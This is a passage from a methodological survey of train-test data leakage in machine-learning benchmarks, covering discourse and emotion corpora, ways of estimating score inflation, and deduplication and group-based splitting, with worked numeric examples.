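Discourse relations are links of meaning, such as cause or contrast, between parts of a text. Two standard corpora for studying them use many of the same *Wall Street Journal* articles. The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) covers more than 2,000 articles. Its annotators label the relation between two stretches of text, often joined by a connective such as "because". The RST Discourse Treebank (RST-DT) follows Rhetorical Structure Theory. Its annotators divide a whole article into small units and join them into a tree. All but four of its 385 articles are also in the current version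 of the PDTB.

The labels partly correspond. What the RST-DT calls "elaboration" is often "expansion" in the PDTB, and both have labels for contrast. Training a model on the RST-DT labels for an article therefore gives it useful information about the PDTB labels for the same article. But some relations in the RST-DT, such as attribution (who said what), are not relations in the PDTB.

This overlap can complicate a result, as in an early study of joint training, *Implicit Discourse Relation Classification via Multi-Task Neural Networks* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2016). The study classified PDTB relations that have no connective to signal them. It trained on sections 2 to 20 of the corpus and tested on sections 21 and 22. It then added training data from the RST-DT, PDTB relations that do have a connective, and automatically labelled sentences from the *New York Times*. The added PDTB relations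 came from sections 0 to 24, which include the test articles, and the paper does not mention removing test articles from the RST-DT data.

Macro-averaged F1 was 37.7 without any additional data. Averaging the paper's scores for the four relation classes gives 40.7 with the RST-DT, 39.0 with the additional PDTB relations and 38.1 with the *New York Times* sentences. Leakage could explain why the RST-DT and PDTB additions, which both draw on the *Wall Street Journal*, helped more than the *New York Times* sentences. Better labels could also explain it, because experts had labelled the RST-DT and PDTB additions, while the *New York Times* sentences had noisy automatic labels. Only a run without the shared articles could separate the two explanations.

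The 2025 edition of DISRPT, a recurring competition in discourse analysis, changed its split to deal with the overlap. Teams in earlier editions often trained one model per dataset, so an article could be in the test set of one corpus and the training set of another without doing harm. The 2025 edition required a single model per task for all 39 datasets. The organisers, Braud, Zeldes and colleagues (2025), write in *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection* that they could not keep a split in which test files from one corpus were in another's training set.

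They kept the RST-DT split and moved the shared PDTB articles to match it. They also put all of sections 21 and 22, which earlier studies had used for testing, into the PDTB test set, and all of sections 0 and 24 into its development set. This nearly doubled the test set, from 91 files to 180, and reduced the training set from 1,992 files to 1,805. Both corpora remain complete, and no article is in the training data of one and the test data of the other. Because the PDTB split changed, PDTB scores are no longer directly comparable with those from earlier editions. *Worth Their Weights?* (2026), a recent comparison of discourse parsers, uses the same split for the RST-DT.

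The new split would not help if a team started from a model already trained on the old split, since some articles have moved from training to test. The rules on the DISRPT website allow teams to use public pretrained models, but not ones trained on tasks that involve the test data, the datasets it comes from or the test data of earlier editions.

To make joint training easier, the organisers also mapped all the corpora's labels to a common set of 17. This reduces label conflict, but Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* that corpora may still use the same label in subtly different ways. Their system, which won the relation classification task, therefore takes the language, corpus and theory behind each example as input. This information raised accuracy by more than 5 points on one German and one Chinese corpus, but had little effect on many others and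 lowered accuracy on some.

### Emotion labels that share only a name

*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (Öhman and Koufakou, 2026) offers evidence on how much harm conflicting labels can do without any shared inputs. It studies three English datasets of emotions in text. GoEmotions consists of Reddit comments, XED of film subtitles and BRIGHTER of social media posts. All three have labels for anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.

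To compare the labels on identical texts, the researchers trained one model with a separate output layer for each of three datasets, then applied all three layers to the same test texts. On 2,765 texts from BRIGHTER, the BRIGHTER layer marked 70.8% as fearful and the GoEmotions layer only 7.6%. Yet both layers ranked the texts in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. The layers therefore differ mainly in how high a text must score to be marked as fearful, and lowering the GoEmotions threshold would remove much of the gap.

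Surprise is a case of irregular conflict. The rank correlation between the XED and BRIGHTER layers was only 0.33 on the same texts, and changing a threshold can't fix this because it doesn't change how the texts are ranked. The BRIGHTER layer ranked 103 texts in its top quarter for surprise that the XED layer ranked in its bottom quarter. BRIGHTER's annotators had marked 64% of those 103 texts as surprised, compared with 29% of all the texts, so the conflict wasn't just noise in the model. But the layers learned from different kinds of text as well as different annotators, so the comparison can't show how much of the conflict comes from the guidelines.

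Öhman and Koufakou also measured the effect of ignoring these differences and merging labels with the same name. The table gives macro F1 on each dataset's own test set, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | BRIGHTER | GoEmotions | XED |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each dataset | 71.3 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| One model, same-named labels merged | 67.2 | 41.8 | 59.1 |
| One model, an output layer for each dataset | 71.5 | 43.2 | 59.5 |

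Merging lowered scores by 4.1 points on BRIGHTER and 5.0 on GoEmotions, but by less than a point on XED. Separate output layers recovered the whole loss on BRIGHTER and 1.4 of the 5.0 points on GoEmotions. The researchers acknowledge that label conflict may not explain all of these losses, because joint training also changes the mix of texts and how much weight each dataset gets.

### Why separate output layers do not prevent leakage

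A model with separate output layers still has a shared part, the encoder, which turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$. Each dataset's layer then makes its own prediction from those numbers:

$$\hat y_T = g_T\big(h(x)\big), \qquad \hat y_C = g_C\big(h(x)\big).$$

This design resolves label conflict because the model can give different answers where the guidelines differ. For example, it can label a curse at the weather as abusive for C and harmless for T.

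But training on C changes the encoder as well as C's output layer. Suppose the model memorises C's label of "abusive" for a shared post. Training will then have moved $h(x)$ for that post towards the values typical of abusive posts. T's output layer takes the same $h(x)$ as input, and it has learned from T's training split that such values usually indicate abuse. It can therefore label the test post correctly even though it was never trained on that post.

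Separate layers can turn a depressed score into an inflated one. Suppose C's files use the reverse of T's codes, so that $r = 0$. A model with a single output that repeated C's labels would get all 200 shared posts wrong, and its total score would fall by 0.2 × 80 = 16 points. With separate layers, the encoder only has to store whether a post is abusive, and each layer can translate that into its own code. If the model has memorised all 200 posts, it gets them all right, and its score rises by 4 points. A tag that identifies each example's corpus, like the one in DeDisCo, can have the same effect.

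The risk also applies to datasets that label the same images for different tasks, such as naming an object and outlining it, because a shared encoder still trains on the test images. The DISRPT organisers' new split avoids this for the two treebanks, whichever design a team chooses, because it keeps each corpus's test articles out of the other's training set.

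## Measuring how much overlap raises a score

Overlap can raise a score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and counting the shared items doesn't show which. *Inflation is* the score a method got minus the score it would have got without the overlap. Usually nobody has trained the model that would give the second score, so measuring inflation takes another training run. Many audits skip that run and instead compare scores on leaked and clean test items, which doesn't measure inflation.

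### Why the gap between leaked and clean items is not inflation

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 posts in test set T are also in the training data. The model labels 95% of those 200 correctly and 75% of the other 800, so its score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 75 = 79%. Without the leaked posts, its score is 75%, which suggests the overlap added 4 points.

But the leaked posts may be easier than the rest. If the model would have labelled 80% of them correctly without the overlap, its score would have been 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 75 = 76%. The overlap then inflates the score by 3 points, and the fourth point comes from the leaked posts being easier.

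Let $s$ be the leaked share of the test set, $a$ the accuracy on leaked items, $c$ the accuracy on the rest, and $b$ the accuracy the model would have had on the leaked items without the overlap. Then

$$\text{inflation} = s\,(a-b), \qquad \text{drop from excluding leaked items} = s\,(a-c).$$

The two are equal only if $b=c$, that is, if the leaked items would have been exactly as hard as the rest without the leak. Measuring $b$ requires a model trained without the overlap.

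| Accuracy on leaked posts without the overlap | Score without the overlap | Inflation | Drop from excluding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79% | 0 points | 4 points |
| 80% | 76% | 3 points | 4 points |
| 75% | 75% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 60% | 72% | 7 points | 4 points |

These formulas assume that the overlap has no effect on the other 800 posts. That assumption can fail. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on versions of half the murder mysteries in a benchmark, its accuracy rose just as much on the other half. Some of that kind of gain is ordinary learning from more data, so the comparison run should replace the leaked items with an equal amount of unrelated data. It should also use the same test set as the original run. Cross-validation and LODO use different test sets, which is one reason the gap between their scores doesn't measure inflation.

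Researchers have estimated inflation in three main ways:

| Design | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score leaked and clean test items separately | One trained model | The two groups may differ in difficulty |
| Retrain without the overlap, and again without as many random items | Several training runs | The control may differ in more than the overlap |
| Add known leaks to clean data | Clean data and several training runs | The added leaks may not resemble natural ones |

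### Splitting the test items under one model

Outsiders often cannot retrain a published model, so they can only split its test items by overlap with its training data. In their pathology audit, Zhang and colleagues compared the accuracy of WSI-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about tissue slides, on benchmark patients who were in its training data and on those who were not.

| Questions | Leaked patients | Clean patients | Gap |
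|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 71.8% of 78 | 64.3% of 14 | 7.5 points |
| Diagnosis | 64.8% of 233 | 61.4% of 44 | 3.4 points |
| Endometrial cancer | 67.4% of 190 | 61.1% of 36 | 6.3 points |
| Endometrial and colon cancer | 65.9% of 325 | 62.1% of 58 | 3.8 points |

Zhang and colleagues rely mainly on the gap being consistent across four subsets that they call independent, but the subsets overlap. The last row includes the endometrial cancer questions, and the clean microscopy and diagnosis questions add up to the same 58 questions, with the same 36 right answers. All four rows seem to reuse one small group of clean questions.

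With so few questions, the 3.8-point gap has a 95% interval from about −10 to +17 points. One more correct answer among the 14 clean microscopy questions would have almost closed the largest gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the effect's size is imprecise. Their result is compatible with substantial inflation or with none, because the clean patients may have been harder cases.

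They also compare published scores from different models. The two highest scores on this benchmark, 89.6% and 82.5%, belong to models whose training data includes 92.3% of its patients. But SlideChat scored 81.2% with no patient overlap, and PathGen-LLaVA scored only 46.5% with 94.3% overlap. The models differ in so many other ways that this comparison provides little evidence about leakage.

A better way to allow for difficulty is to give the same test items to a model that never trained on them. In the example of T, the exposed model labels 95% of the leaked posts and 75% of the others correctly. If the unexposed model scores 80% and 75%, difficulty probably accounts for five points of the exposed model's 20-point gap. This works only if the same posts are hard for both models.

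### Two overlaps that made little difference

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, trained a reward model to check translations of word problems into formal logic. Given a problem and a candidate formula, the model estimates whether the candidate is equivalent to a reference formula that is not included in its input. The test set has 950 candidates for 197 problems. None of its problem identifiers occurred in the training data, but a comparison of the texts showed that 298 candidates (31.4%) belonged to problems whose statements also appeared in training.

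The model's AUROC was 0.961 on all the rows and 0.955 on the 652 without a repeated statement. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen correct item a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference of 0.006 is small for an overlap that affects almost a third of the test. A likely reason is that each label records whether a formula translates its problem correctly, so having seen the problem before doesn't reveal whether a new translation is correct.

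An overlap effect of 0.006 could not plausibly explain the lead of Singh and colleagues' model over the rival methods they tested on the full set, the best of which scored 0.863. But adding deliberately difficult wrong formulas to the training data raised their own model's AUROC by only 0.005, from 0.956 to 0.961. The overlap effect could hide or mimic a gain that small if it differed between the two versions.

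In *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found far less overlap. They trained a model to match images with long captions, using about 27 million images from the web. A copy-detection model flagged 1,195 possible matches between the training images and the 25,417 evaluation images. A manual check confirmed 15 real overlaps, or 0.06% of the evaluation images.

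Woo and colleagues removed the 15 images and their captions and scored three models again. The average R@1, the share of queries for which the right item comes first, changed by at most 0.02 points. For their own model, it rose from 86.89 to 86.91. So few images could hardly have changed the average much, because memorising an image can only help with the queries that involve it. Even on Urban-1k, the benchmark with the highest share of copies, only 2 of 1,000 images were affected, so they could inflate the score there by at most about 0.2 points. It is still uncertain whether the search missed any copies.

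### Retraining without the overlap

Removing leaked items also shrinks the training set, which can itself lower a score. Weck and Serra's *Data Leakage in Cross-Modal Retrieval Training* (2023) used a control to separate this effect from that of removing the leak. They studied SoundDesc, a set of 32,979 recordings from the BBC's sound-effects archive, which models search for a recording that fits a written description. Audio-matching software found copies and partly overlapping recordings on both sides of the dataset's published split.

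Weck and Serra removed the 1,388 of 23,085 training files that had a match in the validation or test data, then retrained the model. They also made three control sets, each with 1,388 randomly chosen files removed. The table shows R@1 for each set, averaged over three training runs.

| Training set | All test items | 648 test items with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.3 | 52.2 |
| Without the matching files | 26.6 | 21.6 |
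| Without as many random files | 29.8 to 30.2 | 49.7 to 50.4 |

Removing the matching files lowered the score by 4.7 points, while removing random files lowered it by 1.1 to 1.5, so the overlap inflated the score by about 3.4 points. The true figure may be a little higher, because the control removed a random 6% of the training files, including about 6% of the leaked ones. A control that removed only unmatched files would have avoided this.

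The last column also shows that leaked items can be misleading about their difficulty. With their copies in training, they looked much easier than the rest of the test set. Without the copies, the score on them was 21.6, below the overall 26.6, so they were harder. Estimating inflation by excluding such items from the test would therefore give too low a figure.

Weck and Serra then made a stricter split that kept recordings with the same date, recordist and topic together. The same method had an R@1 of 20.4 on this split and 27.3 on one that kept only duplicates together. They suggest that similar recordings had been helping the models. But the stricter split can also make the test harder without any leakage, because it puts a whole session's recordings into one test set. The model may then have to pick the right recording of a fly, for example, from several nearly identical ones.

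### Seven malware benchmarks

The choice of control matters more when a dataset contains many copies. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits ten datasets of malicious programs shown as images, usually with one grey pixel per byte. Models have to identify each program's family or type. Programs in a family share code, so different files often produce the same image.

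They retrained models on the seven smaller datasets, first with an ordinary random split and then with a split that kept one image from each group of near-duplicates. The accuracies below are for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The leaked shares for Dumpware10, MaleVis and MalNet-Tiny come from the published splits, so they only approximate the shares in the random split.

| Dataset | Leaked test images | Random split | Deduplicated split | Drop, with 95% interval |
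|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 33% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0.5 ± 0.6 |
| Dumpware10 | 14.6% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 1.3 ± 1.4 |
| AndroDex | 44.3% | 96.3% | 92.7% | 3.7 ± 1.0 |
| Virus-MNIST | Not measured | 92.3% | 87.1% | 5.3 ± 2.0 |
| MaleVis | 50.6% | 96.4% | 90.3% | 6.1 ± 2.5 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 36.2% | 78.7% | 70.3% | 8.4 ± 1.9 |
| MOTIF | Not measured | 63.4% | 52.9% | 10.5 ± 2.2 |

Malimg is one of the two datasets without a measurable drop, although about a third of its test images had a near-duplicate in training. The classifier's high accuracy explains this better than Larson and Leach's claim that both datasets had little or no leakage. The classifier gets 99.1% right without the copies, so by the formula above, a 33% overlap can raise the score by no more than about 0.3 points.

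Their first control for size used as many training images as the deduplicated set, drawn at random from everything outside the deduplicated test set. It failed because many of those images were copies of each other, which left fewer distinct images to learn from. On six of the seven datasets, training on the control gave a lower score than training on the deduplicated set, even though the control could contain copies of the test images.

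To fix this, Larson and Leach first removed every near-duplicate of the test images. They then compared training sets of equal size, with and without images that were duplicates of each other. The duplicates never helped significantly, and at full size they lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points on three datasets. On all five datasets that had shown a drop, training on all the remaining images, up to 2.3 times as many, gave accuracies within 1.3 points of those from training on the deduplicated set. This is good evidence that the smaller training set did not cause the drops.

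But deduplication also changed the test set, since a group of fifty copies that could appear many times in a random split now appears only once. On MaleVis, the largest class grew from 12.9% to 29.4% of the test images. The drops remained on the same five datasets when Larson and Leach gave every class equal weight, so the different mix of classes does not explain all of them. But within a class, images with many copies may be easier to classify than unusual ones. A stricter measurement would keep the deduplicated test images and train with and without their copies, using the same number of distinct images each time.

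They also compared leaked and clean test images with one model, after adjusting for the mix of families. Accuracy was about 21 points higher on the leaked images for MalNet-Tiny and 33 points higher for MOTIF. These gaps are much larger than the drops in the table because they apply only to the leaked part of the test. On MalNet-Tiny's published split, a similar gap of 22 points affects 36.2% of the images, which adds about 8 points to the total score. This is close to the 8.4 points measured by retraining.

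If a study does not control for dataset size, it is hard to tell how much of a drop in score comes from removing leakage. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, tested models that detect passwords and keys left in program code. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A random forest's score fell from 0.89 to 0.77 after they removed exact duplicates, and to 0.65 on test items without exact or near-duplicates. GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code, fell only from 0.97 to 0.90. Removing exact duplicates also cut the dataset from 23,352 examples to 10,226 and changed the test items, so the drops reflect less data and a different test as well as less leakage.

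### Adding leaks on purpose

To measure the effect of leakage, a researcher can add a known amount of it to clean data. Roth (2026) did this in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, using 2,047 tabular datasets with two classes to predict. Each comparison kept the dataset, algorithm, folds and random seed the same and changed only the leak. The effect is the AUC (also called AUROC) with the leak minus the AUC without it.

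In one experiment with six algorithms, Roth copied test rows into the training data at rates of 5%, 10% and 30%. The table gives the mean rise in AUC divided by the standard deviation of the rise across datasets.

| Algorithm | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
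| Nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.38 |

These figures measure how consistently copies helped, not how much they raised AUC, so a small gain can score highly if it is similar on every dataset. In raw AUC, the effect was larger for decision trees than for logistic regression, by 0.011 at the lowest rate and 0.064 at the highest. An unrestricted decision tree can fit every training row exactly, and a nearest-neighbour method stores the rows, so both can look up a copied test item. Logistic regression fits one simple formula to all the rows, so it can't make an exception for each copy.

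For comparison, Roth also found that using the test rows to normalise the inputs had no measurable effect on average, while choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores raised the AUC by 0.040. Differences below about 0.003 could come from the random seed alone.

Dataset size mattered too. When Roth balanced the classes by copying rows from the rarer one, the average inflation fell from 0.247 with 50 rows to 0.069 with 2,000. (The paper is inconsistent about whether these copies crossed from training to test data, so they may not be comparable with the copied test rows.)

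Deliberately adding leaks gives a clear baseline, but the researcher chooses how many to add and of what kind. Roth's copied rows had the right labels, whereas a naturally leaked post may be edited, relabelled or a small part of a large corpus. The results show how such copies can affect a model, but they don't measure how much leakage raised any particular published score. Roth also leaves open whether the results apply to images and text.

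### Overlap between separate corpora

The audio and malware studies measured overlap within datasets, while two other studies looked at models trained on one corpus and tested on another. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared CodeSearchNet, a large collection of program code for pretraining, with five smaller task-specific datasets. In three of the five, 14% to 23% of items had a near-duplicate in CodeSearchNet. The share was below 5% in the other two.

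To measure how much overlap raises a score, one study trained two models from scratch, each on about 129,000 pieces of code. The two training sets shared 100,000 pieces. The other 29,000 overlapped with the task datasets in one set but not in the other. Keeping the sets the same size controls for the amount of training data. The study then trained both models further for each task and compared them on the leaked part of that task's test set.

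The table gives the leaky model's advantage in points. BLEU measures how closely a generated text matches a reference, and MRR measures how near the top a search ranks the right result. Both are on a scale from 0 to 100. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, while LoRA and prefix tuning keep the original parameters fixed and train a small number of new ones.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
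|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Java into C# (BLEU) | 0.14 | 0.96 | 11.25 |
| Describing Python code (BLEU) | 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| Describing Java code (BLEU) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Searching Python code (MRR) | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.21 |

Under full fine-tuning, the difference was statistically significant only for the Java descriptions and the Python search, while with the lighter methods all the differences were significant. Hernández López and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning overwrites some of what the model memorised.

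Most of these effects are tiny when measured over a whole test set. Leaked items make up 14.8% of the Python search test, so a gain of 0.73 points on them adds about 0.1 points to the overall score. The 11-point gain in translation would add about 2.5 points if BLEU were an average over items. The experiment may exaggerate the effect of naturally occurring leakage, because 22% of the leaky pretraining set overlapped with the tasks, compared with about 1.5% of the original collection. The ten repetitions per result varied only the training after pretraining, so they do not measure how much two pretraining runs would differ by chance.

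In *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval* (2022), Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues studied search engines trained on MS MARCO and ORCAS, which together contain over 10 million queries. Among these, they found near-duplicates of 172 of the 250 queries in Robust04, an older test collection. They then built training sets of 1,000 to 128,000 examples in three versions. One had no leaked examples, another had a fixed number (1,000 for Robust04 and 200 for each of two newer collections), and the third used the actual test queries and their relevance judgments.

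The main measure was nDCG@10, which rates the top ten results from 0 to 1. Across five models and three test collections, leaked queries from MS MARCO and ORCAS raised it in nine cases and lowered it in six. Only five of the 15 changes were statistically significant, and two of those were decreases. On Robust04, for example, the BERT-based model monoBERT fell from 0.394 to 0.373, while KNRM, a simpler model, rose from 0.194 to 0.214.

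The rise was enough to move KNRM past Duet, a model that scored 0.201 without leakage. So an overlap with no consistent effect on average can still change a ranking if only one of two models is trained with it. Fröbe and colleagues found that the effects shrank as leaked examples became a smaller share of the training data. That share is far smaller in the full query collections than in most of their experiments. Their search flagged 3,960 possible leaks for Robust04, or about 0.04% of all the queries.

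### What predicts a large effect

The share of test items affected limits how much overlap can raise a score, as in the image-text study, but does not by itself predict the increase. A third of Malimg's test images had near-duplicates in training, and the score hardly changed. Overlap raises a score only if it includes items the model would otherwise get wrong.

More copies of each item should also increase the effect, since each one gives the model another chance to memorise the label. The evidence is indirect, because nobody varied the number of copies while keeping everything else fixed. In the data on passwords and keys, the 13,779 examples include only 653 different ones, an average of 21 copies each, and scores fell sharply without the duplicates. In the search-engine results, diluting the leaked examples among others weakened their effect, which also supports the idea.

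How easily a model can store individual examples affects how much overlap raises its score, but this kind of capacity isn't the same as size. Roth's decision trees and nearest-neighbour models gained more from copies than logistic regression did, but GraphCodeBERT lost much less than a random forest after duplicates were removed. On the five malware datasets with a measurable drop, a nearest-neighbour method lost 17 to 34 points and ResNet-50 lost 4 to 11. The large pretrained networks could also memorise examples, but they did better on items they had not seen, so they had less to gain from memorising.

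The effect of overlap also depends on whether the labels overlap as well as the items. The repeated problem statements in the reward-model study did not include the answers, and their effect was small. On Robust04, all five search models did better after training on the real test judgments than on similar queries with other documents, but on the newest of the three collections none did. The clearest evidence is still the e-waste experiment by Lobandi and colleagues, where near-duplicates made a real difference only when the same models had labelled the training and test images.

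A quick calculation can show whether a training experiment is worth running. If the overlap affects only the leaked items, inflation cannot exceed $s(1-b)$, where $s$ is the leaked share of the test set and $b$ is the model's accuracy on those items without the leak. The 200 copied posts in corpus A make up 20% of the test set, so if a model would label 80% of them correctly anyway, copying can add at most 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. That could explain all of a 2-point lead over a rival trained without A, but not all of a 10-point lead.

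## Filtering overlapping data out of training corpora

When overlap could explain a result, the most direct remedy is to take the overlapping data out of training. This calls for an *exclusion list*: the items, groups or whole corpora that a model must not train on if its score on a given test set is to count. A researcher can build and apply one in seven steps:

1. List every training corpus and the older datasets it came from.
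2. Search all of them for matches with the test set and with each other.
3. Group items that match directly or through a third item.
4. Decide whether to remove single items, groups or whole corpora.
5. Remove them from the training data, or remove their matches from the test set.
6. Search again.
7. Record how many items each step found and removed.

The list in step 1 should include data from earlier stages of training. Yadav and Wilson found 511 of one code-repair dataset's 1,090 test functions in a corpus of bug fixes that another team had used for pretraining.

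Step 6 is necessary because a filter can fail without any error message. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes a first filter that missed the reading benchmark SQuAD v2 because of a preprocessing fault. The filter also mishandled DROP, a benchmark of short questions about a passage. In the VulRepair data, an earlier clean-up by another team left 259 test functions with copies in training because the copies had different weakness tags. Repeating the same search would have missed them again, so the second search should use a different rule, such as ignoring labels and tags.

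### Merging datasets with and without a search for copies

The VulRepair dataset merges two collections, CVEfixes and Big-Vul, and was split at random, apparently on the assumption that they did not overlap. *Multi-LLM Collaboration + Data-Centric Innovation = 2x Better Vulnerability Repair* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that about 60% of the pairs were duplicates.

Researchers who retested the code-repair model VulRepair first removed training items that also appeared in the validation or test data, then validation items that appeared in the test data, and finally 94 repeats within the test set. This reduced the dataset from 8,482 pairs to 5,800. When they retrained the model on the filtered data, the share of functions for which its repair exactly matched the human programmers' fell from 44.2% to 10.2%. A faulty replication does not explain the drop, because their run on the original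 data had come within 0.2 points of the published score.

The training set also shrank by about a third, but that probably accounts for just a few of the 34 points. When Yadav and Wilson removed the copies from the test set instead, which kept more training data, the model still scored only 13.2%.

In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built PrimeVul, a dataset for detecting vulnerabilities, by merging the security fixes from Big-Vul, CVEfixes, CrossVul and DiverseVul with the functions those fixes changed. They stripped the spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function and hashed the result. They discarded a function as unchanged if its hash was the same before and after a fix, and kept only one function for each remaining hash. After labelling the functions, they removed duplicates again.

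Removing duplicates by hashing can miss copies if spacing is not normalised first. DiverseVul removed duplicates this way, and 3.3% of its vulnerable test functions still had a copy in the training data. The rate was 12.7% for Big-Vul and 18.9% for CVEfixes. PrimeVul has none, though this counts only exact copies.

Ding and colleagues also split PrimeVul by date and kept all functions from one fix on the same side of the split, since programmers often correct the same flaw in several functions at once. The language model StarCoder2 reached an F1 of 68.3 when trained and tested on Big-Vul, and 18.1 when trained and tested on PrimeVul. PrimeVul also has more accurate labels, a smaller share of vulnerable functions and newer code in its test set, so the gap does not measure how much leakage inflated the Big-Vul score.

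PrimeVul's clean split does not prevent leakage if a researcher adds one of the datasets it was built from to the training data. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, compared seven vulnerability datasets and found 69.8% of PrimeVul's pairs in DiverseVul. An overlap rate also depends on which dataset is the denominator. The pairs that PrimeVul shares with CVEfixes make up 27.2% of PrimeVul but only 7.4% of CVEfixes. Anyone testing on PrimeVul needs the overlap as a share of PrimeVul, and preferably of its test split alone.

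### Why grouping comes before splitting

Suppose a researcher is about to split a pool of posts into training and test data, and the pool contains the five posts below. Each post after the first adds one word to the post before it. Two posts count as a match if the Jaccard similarity of their word pairs is at least 0.6.

| Post | Text, normalised | Similarity to previous post | Similarity to post 1 |
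|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody wants you here so just leave | – | – |
| 2 | nobody wants you here so just leave now | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 3 | nobody wants you here so please just leave now | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 4 | nobody wants you around here so please just leave now | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 5 | nobody wants you around here so please just leave us now | 0.73 | 0.33 |

Each post matches only its neighbours in the table. If the researcher splits the pool first and post 1 ends up in the test set, a search for its matches in the training data finds only post 2. Posts 3, 4 and 5 stay in the training data with the same insult and label as post 1.

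Grouping the posts before splitting keeps all five together, in either the training data or the test set. If the test set is already fixed, as T is, filtering removes every training post that shares a group with a test post. Post 1 is in T, so the other four are removed from the training data.

To form such groups, a program starts with each item in its own group and merges two groups whenever an item in one matches an item in the other. Larson and Leach did this in their malware audit. Test questions need grouping too. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports near-duplicates within and across benchmarks. Two items in HellaSwag, for example, describe the same kite surfer and differ mainly in a final clause. The study deliberately leaks some benchmark questions and holds others back for comparison, so without a check, one near-duplicate could be leaked while the other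 is counted among the supposedly clean questions.

Lobandi and colleagues used a different rule for their e-waste photographs. An image without a group becomes a centre and takes in every other ungrouped image close enough to it. Applied to the five posts in order, this rule gives the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}, so posts 2 and 3 could end up on opposite sides of the split even though they match. They report a leakage rate of 0 for their split, compared with 0.75 for a random one. But they define leakage as a test image having a group mate in training, so a test image could still have a near-duplicate in training from a neighbouring group.

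### When everything ends up in one group

Merging items that are linked only through third items can also make groups too large. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, studied six collections of instructions and similar texts. They grouped passages by near-duplicate text, by shared document, and by both. In Doc2Dial, a collection of government-service documents, the largest group held 1.3% of the passages when they used text alone and 1.6% when they used documents alone. When they used both, it held 98.8%, because one sentence that appears in two documents puts all the passages from both in the same group. Using both also put 41.6% of the passages in a collection of repair guides into the largest group, and between 1.5% and 13.8% in the other four collections.

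A useful split is impossible when one group holds nearly all the data. One option is to group by fewer criteria. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) tests a system for moving databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL on 1,833 pairs. Grouping them by both correct answer and documentation topic joined 96% of the pairs into one group. Grouping by answer alone gave 664 groups, the largest with 2.8% of the pairs, and the share of test items whose answer also occurred in training fell from 72% to zero. However, 88 of the 113 topics in the new test set still had items in training, so the split cannot support claims about unfamiliar topics.

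Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, keep the criteria and split the large group instead. Their program finds clusters of closely linked items, assigns whole clusters to training or test, and then deletes every training item that matches a test item. This last step removes only direct matches, although they write that it eliminates potential leakage. If the program split the five posts between posts 2 and 3 and put the first two in the test set, it would delete post 3 but leave posts 4 and 5 in training.

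### Removing items, authors or whole corpora

How much to remove depends on the kind of overlap. Suppose corpora A, B and C hold 10,000 posts each. T's authors wrote 3,000 of the posts in B. They also wrote 600 posts in each of A and C, and each 600 includes the 200 copies of T's posts. The table shows how many posts each level of removal would take out.

| What the researcher removes | A | B | C | What can still leak |
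|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that match a post in T | 200 | 0 | 200 | Missed rewrites, shared authors, shared sources |
| All posts by T's authors | 600 | 3,000 | 600 | Copies under another name, shared sources |
| The whole corpus | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Copies in other corpora |

Filtering out single items removes 2% of A and C and nothing from B. All 200 copies in C should be removed, including those whose labels differ from T's, because a model can learn to convert one team's labels into the other's. Whether removing single items is enough for A depends on how well the search detects edited posts. Removing whole groups is safer, and the amount of extra data lost depends on their size.

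*SE(3)-Equivariant Ternary Complex Prediction Towards Target Protein Degradation* (2025) describes a model that predicts how a drug-like molecule holds two proteins together. To remove overlapping data by group, its developers clustered similar proteins and excluded from training every example in a cluster that contained a test item. This removed 16 training examples for one class of molecule, which had 22 test items, and 182 for another, which had 94. The developers used the excluded examples as validation data, but choosing a model by its score on examples that resemble the test items favours models that happen to suit those items.

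Only removal by author fixes B without discarding it. It would remove 4,200 of the 30,000 posts and leave 7,000 in B. If the claim is only about new posts by known authors, removing the matching items is enough, and most of that loss is unnecessary. Removal by source drops every post from T's forum instead of every post by T's authors. How much this removes depends on each corpus's share of posts from that forum, and a corpus drawn entirely from it would be left empty.

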